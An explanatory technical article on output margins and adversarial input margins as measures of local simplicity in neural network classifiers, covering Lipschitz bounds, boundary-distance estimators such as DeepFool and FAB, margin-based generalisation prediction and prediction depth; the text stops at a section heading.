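# Output margin and adversarial input margin as measures of how simple a learned function is locally

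## What the two margins measure and what a locally simple function is

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "lorry". A neural network classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The output margin and the adversarial input margin both measure how far a prediction is from changing. The output margin at an input is the highest logit minus the second highest. The adversarial input margin, or input margin, is the length of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class.

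Margins are older than deep learning. The support vector machine, a linear classifier from the 1990s, chooses the boundary between two classes that lies farthest from the nearest training points. For a linear classifier with two classes, the output margin and the input margin differ only by a constant factor. In a deep network, that factor varies from input to input. Mouton (2024) points out in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that researchers nevertheless use the word "margin" alone for the output margin, the input margin and the hidden margin, which is the distance to the boundary in the activations of an inner layer.

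Researchers have also treated both margins as signs that a network computes a simple function near a given input. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) calls them "known measures of the simplicity of a learned function" and compares their size for easy and hard images. Whether they measure simplicity depends on what "simple" means, and this literature uses the word in at least six senses.

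### Definitions

Write z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on for the logits at an input x, and let i be the predicted class. The output margin is

m(x) = zᵢ(x) − max zⱼ(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than i.

Computing the output margin takes one run of the network. Logits have no fixed unit, but the softmax function turns them into probabilities using only the differences between them, so with two classes an output margin of 8 corresponds to a probability of about 99.97% for the predicted class. A common variant, which appears in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), subtracts the highest other logit from the correct label's logit. It equals the output margin when the network classifies the input correctly and is negative when it doesn't.

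The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so the output margin is zero there. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set where zᵢ − zⱼ = 0. Parts of that set where a third class has a higher logit than either separate nothing, and do not count here. The input margin is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

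d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ has a different predicted class from x.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, equivalently define d(x) as the radius of the largest ball around x in which the prediction never changes. Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for deep networks of ordinary size, so experiments use estimates.

The bars ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Three norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Brightening every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. The choice of norm also affects which changes count as smallest. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial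 Manipulation*, note that minimal ℓ∞ changes are slight but alter every pixel, while minimal ℓ1 changes alter only a few pixels, in the extreme case just one.

### A linear example

Suppose a two-class classifier takes inputs (x, y) and its logit difference z₁ − z₂ is 3x + 4y − 5. At the point (3, 1) the difference is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the classifier predicts class 1 with an output margin of 8. The decision boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 5. The gradient of the difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so moving one unit in the steepest downhill direction lowers the difference by 5. Bringing it from 8 to 0 takes 8/5 = 1.6 units, so the input margin in the ℓ2 norm is 1.6, and the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28).

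Two changes of scale pull the margins apart:

| Change | Logit difference | Input | Output margin | Gradient norm | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x + 4y − 5 | (3, 1) | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Weights times 10 | 30x + 40y − 50 | (3, 1) | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Inputs times 100 | 0.03x + 0.04y − 5 | (300, 100) | 8 | 0.05 | 160 |

Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten increases the output margin but doesn't move the boundary, so the input margin and every predicted class stay the same. Recording the inputs in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the input margin by a hundred, while the output margin of the equivalent classifier stays the same. Similarly, the input margin for images with pixel values from 0 to 255 is 255 times that of the equivalent classifier for images scaled from 0 to 1. Input margins from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same norm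 and the same scaling of the data.

Which of two functions has the larger input margin can depend on the norm. For 3x + 4y − 5 at (3, 1), the input margin is 1.6 in ℓ2, about 1.14 in ℓ∞ (both coordinates move at once) and 2 in ℓ1 (only y moves). The function 5x − 7 has the same output margin of 8 at (3, 1), but its input margin is 1.6 in all three norms. The two input margins are therefore equal in ℓ2, but the second function has the larger one in ℓ∞ and the first has the larger one in ℓ1.

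### The general relation between the margins

For a linear function, the input margin is the output margin divided by the gradient norm. For a curved function, this equation becomes an inequality that involves a Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For a smooth function, the smallest such L is the steepest slope anywhere.

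Let gⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ be the lead of the predicted class over class j, with Lipschitz constant Lⱼ. The prediction can change to j only once gⱼ has fallen to zero. A change δ to the input lowers gⱼ by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖, so it must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≥ gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The smallest of these ratios over all rival classes is a lower bound on the input margin, and if L is the largest of the Lⱼ, then

d(x) ≥ m(x)/L.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give this short proof in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and extend it to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They picture the bound as a double cone. Near x, the graph of gⱼ must stay between two lines with slopes Lⱼ and −Lⱼ, and the lower line reaches zero at distance gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ from x.

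The inequality gives only a lower bound on the input margin, and that bound can be very loose. For example, if a logit difference in one dimension stays at 8 until x = 10 and then drops with slope 100, the bound at x = 0 is 8/100 = 0.08, while the true input margin is 10.08. Hein and Andriushchenko anticipated this in 2017. They argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, so a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space mostly reflects the transitions. For their bound, they use only the steepest slope within a ball of radius R around x, cap the guarantee at R, and choose the R that gives the largest guarantee, which is 10 in this example. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

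Some versions of the bound use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole logit vector instead of the difference between two logits. This gives a weaker guarantee because two logits can move in opposite directions. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the bound as m(x)/(√2·L) for ℓ2 changes to the input and m(x)/(2L) for ℓ∞ changes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, presents the same underlying relation as the basic robustness guarantee for multiclass classifiers.

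### Why the output margin needs normalising

The effect in the table's row with tenfold weights also occurs in real networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that multiplying the top layer's weights by a large constant multiplies every output margin by that constant but leaves the classification error unchanged. A theory that predicted good test performance from raw output margins could therefore be made to predict perfect performance just by scaling up those weights. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) point out that in a ReLU network without constant terms, scaling all the weights by a factor scales the logits by that factor raised to the number of layers, so doubling the weights of a ten-layer network multiplies its output margins by 1,024.

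Ordinary training pushes in the same direction. For a correct prediction between two classes with output margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This is about 0.0003 at m = 8 and about 10⁻³⁵ at m = 80, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that once the training error is zero, driving the loss towards zero requires the outputs, and therefore the weights, to go to infinity. A raw output margin therefore depends partly on how long the network was trained.

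The remedy is to divide the output margin by a measure of the network's scale. Farhang and colleagues define a normalised output margin as the output margin divided by the product of a weight term and the norm of the input. They study two weight terms. The simpler is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, with a correction for layer size. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The other is the spectral complexity from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, which is based mainly on the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

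Because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, the product of the spectral norms is also a Lipschitz constant for the network's logits. Dividing the output margin by √2 times this product gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 input margin. The output margin normalised this way is a crude estimate of the input margin. Weng and colleagues report that the layer-by-layer product often gives a very loose bound, so the estimate is usually far too low.

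Rescaling a network's weights can change its hidden margins without changing its input margins. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) describes how multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant greater than 1, and dividing those of the next layer by the same constant, increases distances measured between the two layers while the network computes exactly the same function. Hidden margins therefore need to be normalised, which that paper does using the spread of the activations in the layer.

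### What "locally simple" can mean

How simple a function is depends on which inputs one considers. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) compares x³ sin(x) with x. The function x³ sin(x) looks far more complicated, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is practically zero, while x still slopes. A network can likewise be complicated over its whole input space and simple near the data, though "simple" still needs a definition.

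In the most direct sense, a function is locally simple at a point if its prediction stays the same throughout a ball around that point. The input margin is the radius of the largest such ball, so it measures only the distance to the nearest boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures the distance to the boundary separately along each direction and finds it short along a few directions and long along most others. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers per image, typically only 10 to 15 independent directions in the input had much effect on the last inner layer. Two inputs with the same input margin can therefore be at very different distances from the boundary in other directions. An output margin implies an unchanged prediction in a ball only when combined with a Lipschitz constant.

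A function can also be called locally simple if its gradient is small, so that small changes to the input barely move the output. Novak and colleagues measure this with the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of all outputs with respect to all inputs. For small random noise, the expected squared change in the output is the noise variance times the square of this norm. The norm is therefore an average-case measure, while the input margin is a worst-case one. Neither margin determines the gradient of the logits. In the linear example, the gradient norm was 5 or 50 at the same input margin, and moving the point changes the output margin but not the gradient.

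Novak and colleagues used probabilities as the outputs, and for these a large output margin does go with a small gradient at the point, provided the logit gradients are not too large. Softmax flattens out as the network becomes confident, and they derive that the slope of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). In the linear example, the slope at (3, 1) is about 0.0017. Multiplying the weights by ten reduces it to below 10⁻³³ but makes the slope on the boundary ten times larger. Rescaling the weights can therefore flatten the function at a point without increasing the point's distance to the boundary.

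Low curvature is another distinct property, meaning that the gradient changes little from place to place. A linear function has zero curvature everywhere, even very close to its boundary, where both margins are almost zero, so a small margin does not imply a complicated function. Curvature can also be high where the margins are large, because the logits can rise and fall steeply inside the ball as long as the same class stays on top. The definition of the input margin does limit the curvature of a decision boundary that curves around the point. Where it is nearest the point, such a boundary cannot curve more tightly than a sphere whose radius is the input margin, as Paiton and colleagues note in their measurements of boundary curvature. Experiments are needed to establish any link between the margins and the curvature of the logits, or of boundaries that bulge towards the point.

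For ReLU networks, we can count linear regions instead of measuring curvature. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function on each, so it bends only where regions meet. Novak and colleagues count how many times the region changes along a closed path near a data point. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a smoother quantity called local complexity, which is the expected density of the borders between regions near the data when small random noise shifts the network's constant terms. They prove that it puts an upper bound on the function's total variation, meaning how much its value changes over the data. Neither margin appears in these definitions. A ball with one predicted class can contain thousands of regions, and a decision boundary can cut through the middle of a single region.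 Patel and Montúfar treat the connection with robustness as a question that needs a theoretical answer.

In the theory of computation, a function is simple if it has a short description, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Inside a ball where the prediction is constant, the map from inputs to predicted classes has a very short description, the name of the class. The logits and the network as a whole may still have long descriptions. Novak and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to put a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity into practice for natural images. They preferred to assume that the true class stays the same when the input changes slightly, which is a different assumption and easier to defend.

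Baldock and colleagues also interpret simplicity in terms of computation. At each layer of a network, they classify an input by a vote among the 30 training examples with the nearest activations. The input's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. A low prediction depth means that the later layers don't change the answer. Neither margin is defined in terms of layers, so the association that Baldock and colleagues reported between large margins and low prediction depth is an empirical finding.

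The phrase "known measures of simplicity" is therefore accurate for the input margin under one of the six readings, in which simplicity means that the prediction stays unchanged. It isn't accurate for the raw output margin under any of the six without further information about the network's scale or slope.

### Generalisation gap, adversarial training and rank correlation

Much of the interest in local simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which suggests that a simpler function should do better on new data. Researchers usually test this with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on held-out test data. A network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of ten percentage points. When all the networks in a comparison fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking them by smallest gap is effectively the same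 as ranking them by highest test accuracy.

Adversarial training is the main way to deliberately enlarge input margins. During training, a search procedure looks for small changes to each input that cause errors, and the network then learns from the altered inputs with their original labels. Early versions gave limited protection, and Hein and Andriushchenko noted in 2017 that the trained classifiers were again vulnerable to new alterations. More recently, Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The decision boundaries of the adversarially trained networks were both flatter and farther from the images. Each property is a sense in which a function can be locally simple, and neither implies the other by definition. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

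Many of the experiments test whether two measures rank items in the same order, and the standard statistic for this is the Kendall rank correlation. Each pair of items scores +1 if both measures order it the same way and −1 if they disagree, and the correlation is the average score over all pairs. Suppose three images have output margins of 8, 5 and 3 and input margins of 1.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The measures agree on two pairs and disagree on the third, so the correlation is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Multiplying all the output margins by ten would not change it. Without ties, a correlation of 0.6 means agreement on 80% of pairs. The three images are consistent with the Lipschitz bound for any L of at least 12.5, even though the two margins rank them differently. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, the bound alone does not force the two margins into the same order.

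## How the distance to the decision boundary is estimated

Computing the output margin takes one run of the network, but the input margin is harder to compute because it requires finding the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and an image can change in thousands of independent directions. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

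Some methods compute the distance exactly. Each linear region of a ReLU network corresponds to a pattern of units that are on or off, and the nearest boundary point within a region is easy to find. A solver can search through the patterns and rule out many at once, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein say that exact methods need too much computation to be practical for large, normally trained networks.

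Finding a differently classified input at distance r proves that the input margin is at most r, and proving that no change shorter than r alters the prediction shows that the margin is at least r. The common estimate that takes the least computation establishes neither bound.

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Take a two-class network with a single number x as input and a single ReLU unit, whose logit difference is

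h(x) = 2 − x up to x = 1, and h(x) = 1 − 10(x − 1) beyond it.

At x = 0 the output margin is 2. The difference reaches zero at x = 1.1, so the input margin is 1.1. The main methods give these results from x = 0:

| Method | What it does | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate | Extends the slope at x in a straight line to zero | 2 | None |
| DeepFool | Repeats the one-step move until the class changes | 2 | Upper bound |
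| DeepFool with continued projection | Repeats the move until the point settles on the boundary | 1.1 | Upper bound |
| FAB | Repeats the move with a pull towards the starting point | 1.1 | Upper bound |
| Constrained optimisation | Minimises the distance over points on the boundary | 1.1 | Upper bound |
| Global Lipschitz bound | Divides the output margin by the steepest slope anywhere | 0.2 | Lower bound |
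| Linear-region bound | Measures the distance to the nearest bend in the function | 1 | Lower bound |

### The one-step estimate

As before, let gⱼ be the lead of the predicted class over class j. The one-step estimate replaces gⱼ by its tangent at x:

gⱼ(x + δ) ≈ gⱼ(x) + ∇gⱼ(x)·δ.

Among changes δ of a given ℓ2 length, the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers the linear approximation to gⱼ the most, by ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖‖δ‖. The nearest point where the approximation reaches zero is therefore at distance gⱼ(x)/‖∇gⱼ(x)‖ from x. The estimated distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these ratios over the rival classes.

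For other norms, Hölder's inequality gives |∇gⱼ·δ| ≤ ‖∇gⱼ‖_q‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When the change is measured in ℓ∞, the gradient must be measured in ℓ1, and vice versa. In the earlier linear example, 3x + 4y − 5 at (3, 1), dividing the function's value, 8, by the gradient norm gives distances of 8/(3 + 4) in ℓ∞ and 8/4 in ℓ1.

The estimate requires one run of the network and a gradient for each class. Some researchers save time by considering only the class with the second-highest logit, but its boundary is not always the nearest. For example, if the top logit leads the second-highest by 3 and the gradient norm is 2, the estimated distance is 1.5. If it leads another class's logit by 5 and the gradient norm is 10, the estimated distance to that class's boundary is 0.5.

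The formula resembles the Lipschitz bound m(x)/L, but it divides by the slope at x instead of the steepest slope the input could cross as it changes. The estimate can therefore be too large or too small. In the example it is too large, because the function steepens after x = 1. If the function instead fell with slope 10 up to x = 0.1 and slope 1 after that, the true distance would again be 1.1, but the estimate would be 0.2.

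The formula's use of logits also matters. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(m/2), where m is the output margin, and the same derivation gives sinh(m)/‖∇m‖ instead of m/‖∇m‖. In the linear example, where m = 8 and the gradient norm is 5, the estimate from probabilities would be about 298, while the estimate from logits gives the true distance of 1.6. Softmax is nearly flat at confident predictions, so a linear approximation there greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary.

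### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the one-step estimate into a search. At each step the algorithm linearises the leads at the current point xₖ, picks the class j with the smallest ratio, and moves to that class's linearised boundary:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − gⱼ(xₖ)/‖∇gⱼ(xₖ)‖² · ∇gⱼ(xₖ).

DeepFool moves the input in steps, computing new gradients at each step, and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The estimate is the distance from the original input to the final point. Because the final point has a different class, this distance is an upper bound on the input margin. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool this way in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. When a search failed, they added random noise to the image and ran DeepFool again until it succeeded. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural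 Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic that works well in practice but does not guarantee the smallest change.

When the input is a single number, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero, except that it stops as soon as the class changes. In the example, the first step goes from 0 to 2, where h is −9. The class has changed, so DeepFool returns 2, although this is 0.9 past the boundary. A version that kept projecting would use the slope at x = 2, which is −10, to move back by 0.9 and reach the boundary at 1.1 on its second step.

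Mouton built such a version to measure margins. It lets the point move backwards after crossing the boundary, keeps pixel values within their valid range, and stops when the distance settles. It also multiplies each step by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.25, the point in the example goes to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156, then moves slowly back towards 1.1. On ten image classifiers, smaller learning rates needed more steps but found closer boundary points.

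Continued projection still isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point. Suppose that, moving left from zero, h rose to 2.1 at x = −0.1 and then fell by 10 per unit. The nearest boundary point would be at x = −0.31, but every version of DeepFool would start by moving right.

### FAB and other minimum-norm attacks

An attack, in this literature, is an algorithm that looks for input changes that cause errors, and a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest one. With many inputs, reaching the boundary is only part of the task, because the path may have drifted sideways. Croce and Hein point out that nothing in DeepFool's update keeps the point near the original input. Their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, adds this in several steps:

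1. It linearises the network at the current point and picks the nearest linearised boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. It projects both the current point and the original input onto that boundary. The projection finds the closest point that also has valid pixel values, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly past the boundary. The original input gets less weight when the current point is already close to the boundary, since the linearisation is most reliable near the current point.
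4. If the class has changed, it records the distance and moves the point a tenth of the way back towards the original input. The search then continues from there.
5. At the end, it searches the line between the original input and the best point found for a closer crossing, which takes three more runs of the network.

In the example, ignoring the slight overshoot, FAB first lands at 2 and steps back to 1.8. It then uses the slope there to estimate that the boundary is at 1.1. FAB can also restart from random points around the original input, so it may find a boundary that the gradient at the original input points away from.

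Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change FAB's result, because the constant cancels in every projection. It can change the result of attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When the logits are large enough, that gradient practically vanishes at correctly classified inputs, so the attack can fail even when the boundary is close.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes a boundary projection attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to shorten the distance to the original input.

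### Solving for the closest boundary point

A general-purpose optimiser can also estimate the input margin directly from its definition. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, minimise the distance to the original input while requiring that the predicted class and a rival class have equal outputs and that no other class has a higher one. A solution lies on the boundary, so its distance is an upper bound on the margin, up to the numerical tolerance allowed in making the two outputs equal. The problem has many local minima, and there is no guarantee that the optimiser has found the best one.

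Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the method on a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. To keep the problem small, they described each image by 200 wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. Algorithms from several software packages almost always converged to the same point, although for fewer than 5% of images one family found closer points than the others. The agreement suggests the distances were usually close to the true minimum, at least for this small network.

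They then compared these distances with the one-step estimate. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor that reached 20 or more for images farther away. The gradient's direction was more useful than its length. Following that direction until the class changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the shortest distance found, although for 7% of images the path left the range of valid images first. This line search takes little more computation than the one-step estimate, and it finds an actual point on the boundary. In the example, it would return a distance of 1.1.

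Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also show problems with fixed-budget attacks, which look for the worst error within a given distance instead of the nearest error. For one image, an attack with a budget of 0.5 returned an altered image at distance 0.494, while the closest boundary point they found was at 0.178. Another image was 2.14 from its closest known boundary point, so the same budget would produce no altered image.

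Mouton applied constrained optimisation to full images. Measuring 10,000 training images in each of 99 networks, with nine rival classes per image, required 8.91 million separate optimisations, which ran on 240 processor cores. The modified DeepFool was more accurate on the ten networks mentioned above, finding shorter distances than the optimiser at every learning rate below 1.

### How much the attacks differ

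Since all these searches give upper bounds, the shortest distance found for an image is the best estimate so far. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses the shortest distance that any attack found for each image as the reference for ranking 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

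The benchmark's score uses a curve that shows what share of the images the network still classifies correctly as the permitted change grows. The area under this curve equals the average distance that the attack found, with images that were misclassified from the start counting as zero. If ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ the distance at which the combined attacks have changed every prediction, A the attack's area up to ε₀ and A* the reference area, then

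score = (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*).

A score of 100% means that the attack matched the shortest known distance on every image. A lower score can make a large error look small. For example, if ρ and ε₀ are both 1 and the average reference distance is 0.2, an attack with a score of 67% has an average distance of about 0.46, more than twice the reference.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best ℓ2 attacks scored 98.9%. DDN, which controls the length of the change to the input separately from its direction, scored 98.0%, FAB 96.8% and DeepFool 67.2%. DeepFool needed only 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while DDN used about 1,000 of each. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN had the top ℓ2 score at 92.9%, while the better DeepFool implementation in the bottom group scored 40.6%.

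One of the five networks has a defence that makes its gradients uninformative. On that network, FAB scored 1.4% and DeepFool 1.2%, while the best attack scored 95.8%. On the other four, the original FAB code scored between 84% and 97%. Croce and Hein had described FAB as robust to gradient masking. It does avoid the masking caused by large logits, but it still needs gradients that point roughly towards the boundary.

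The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the attack is implemented. APGD, a fixed-budget attack, scored 95.9% for ℓ2 changes on ImageNet in one library and 36.2% in its original code. The two versions used different loss functions by default. Readers therefore can't judge the accuracy of a published input margin from the attack's name alone.

### Lower bounds and exact distances

Any attack, however good, may miss a closer boundary point. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, which must hold for every possible change. The global Lipschitz bound is a crude lower bound. In the example, the steepest slope is 10, so the bound is 2/10 = 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko's local version allows using only the slopes within a distance of 1, which raises the bound to 1.

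Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, derive a bound from the linear region around x. They compute two distances. The first, d_D, is the one-step estimate. The second, d_B, is the distance to the edge of the region, where some ReLU unit switches on or off. If aᵤ(x) is the input to unit u, then

d_B(x) = the smallest |aᵤ(x)|/‖∇aᵤ(x)‖ over all hidden units u.

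This is the one-step formula applied to each hidden unit, and here it is exact because every aᵤ is linear within the region.

If d_D ≤ d_B, the one-step estimate is exactly the input margin. The network is linear inside the region, so it equals its tangent there, and no decision boundary point inside the region is closer than d_D. Any decision boundary point outside the region is at least d_B away, so it cannot be closer either. If d_B < d_D, the prediction cannot change before the edge of the region, so d_B is a certified lower bound on the input margin.

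At x = 0 in the example, d_B is 1 and d_D is 2, so the method guarantees a distance of at least 1. At x = 1.08, the logit difference is 0.2 and the slope is −10, so the linearised boundary is 0.02 away. The edge of the region is farther, at 0.08, so the input margin is exactly 0.02. Croce and colleagues also describe how to improve the bound by checking neighbouring regions. From x = 0, checking the region beyond x = 1 would give the true distance of 1.1.

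In normally trained networks, the linear regions are too small for the bound to be of much use. Croce and colleagues obtained exact distances for up to 99% of test points, but only in networks they had trained to have large linear regions. The other certificates they tried also often guaranteed nothing useful for networks with adversarial training alone, even where attacks had difficulty finding errors. The true margin in such a network can lie anywhere between the certified lower bound and the much larger upper bound from attacks.

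### One-step and iterative estimates on the same networks

The one-step estimate remains common because it takes little compute. Mouton tested how much accuracy it loses, using networks from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a 2020 competition to rank trained networks by how well they generalise. The competition's 550 networks form eight groups, called tasks. Networks within a task share a dataset but differ in properties such as depth, width and batch size.

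For the direct comparison, Mouton measured the distance to the decision boundary for 500 training images in each of 20 networks, ten from Task 1 and ten from Task 4. The reference method was the modified DeepFool with a learning rate of 0.25 and 100 steps. At the points it found, the two highest logits differed by at most 0.0001.

In Task 1, which uses CIFAR-10, the one-step estimate overestimated the average input margin for all ten networks. In Task 4, it was nearly accurate, with slight errors in both directions. In both tasks, the two methods agreed on images very close to the boundary and diverged as the distance grew. This fits the result about linear regions, because the function can have more bends between the image and the boundary when the boundary is farther away. For hidden margins in the first layer, the one-step estimate was sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low in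 Task 1, and slightly too low in Task 4.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had found only underestimates, on a network with smooth units instead of ReLUs. Overestimates are easier to establish than underestimates, because both studies compare the one-step estimate with an upper bound on the true distance. An estimate above that bound is certainly too large, but one below it could still be correct if the search missed a closer point. A missed point is unlikely to explain a factor of 20 when several optimisers agree, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

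Mouton then asked whether better estimates would make margins better predictors of generalisation. For every network in the competition, Mouton averaged the margins of 5,000 training images and compared the ranking by average margin with the ranking by test accuracy. The Kendall rank correlations, averaged over the eight tasks, were:

| Estimate | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
|---|---|---|
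| One-step | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Modified DeepFool, learning rate 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Modified DeepFool, learning rate 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Estimating the distance more accurately barely changed the result. The largest improvement over the one-step estimate on any single task was 0.097. In Task 1, where the one-step estimate was least accurate, the most accurate method changed the correlation for input margins from 0.03 to −0.16. All the DeepFool measurements took about 14 days on one graphics processor. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel had likewise found in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) that the one-step estimate predicted generalisation better than iterative DeepFool. They used the one-step estimate as the baseline for their constrained margins, which allow changes only along the main directions of variation in the data.

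Mouton concludes that measurement error is not the main reason why margins sometimes fail to predict generalisation. The evidence supports this for averages over thousands of images, where an error that affects all networks similarly leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparisons between individual images are more vulnerable to measurement error, because the one-step estimate is least reliable for the images with the largest margins. In addition, when the runner-up class has the nearest linearised boundary, the numerator of the estimate is the output margin. If gradient norms also vary little from image to image, output margins and one-step input margins will give nearly the same ranking of images, wherever the true boundary lies.

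## Prediction depth: easy examples have larger margins

Baldock and colleagues found the link between large margins and low prediction depth in experiments in 2021. They used prediction depth to measure how much of a network's computation goes into each prediction. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a plain fully connected network with seven hidden layers on each of four image datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

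### Computing prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues classify an image at a given layer by a vote among its 30 nearest training images at that layer, and they call this a probe. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe and all later probes agree with the network's prediction. In VGG16 they placed probes at the input, after each convolution and after the softmax, so depth can range from 0 to 14.

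Suppose a small network predicts "deer", and its probes, from the input to the softmax, return horse, deer, horse, deer and deer. Counting the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3. The agreement at layer 1 does not count because the next probe disagrees. If all five probes return "deer", the depth is 0, and comparing raw pixels already gives the network's answer. Prediction depth compares the probes with the network's own prediction, not the true label, so a misclassified image also has a depth, which can be low.

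The number of neighbours matters little, since using 3, 10 or 30 changed the probes' accuracy about as much as training with a different random seed did. The type of probe matters more. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, and found that it could separate the whole CIFAR-10 training set after VGG16's first convolution, so it would have given nearly all training images very low depths.

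Most of the computation in measuring prediction depth goes to searching for neighbours at every layer. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a visual analysis tool that uses prediction depth to measure how difficult an image is for a network. The tool speeds up the search by using approximate neighbours and compressed activations.

### Learning time and consistency

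Baldock and colleagues compared an image's prediction depth with its iteration learned, the first training step from which the network's predicted class for that image no longer changes. In VGG16, predictions for images with low depths tended to settle early. For images held out of training, the correlations between depth and iteration learned were 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.77 on SVHN and 0.70 on CIFAR-10.

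To measure how far separately trained networks agree, they also trained 250 networks for each dataset and architecture, each time holding out a random tenth of the data. The consensus class of an image is the majority prediction of the networks that did not train on it, and its consistency is the share of those networks that predict this class. Images with low average depths nearly always had high consistency. As depth increased, the lowest consistency fell roughly linearly, although some images with high depths still had consistent predictions. An image's depth in one network also predicted how far 24 other networks would agree on it.

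Accuracy was higher at low depths because consistent predictions are usually correct. However, networks regularly misclassified birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes at low depths. Later layers can also turn a correct early prediction into a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 CIFAR-10 images that had a high depth when held out and a low depth when included in training. ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly when they were held out, while the probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. This gap can't be used directly to improve a classifier, because finding these images required training on them with their labels.

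### The margin correlations

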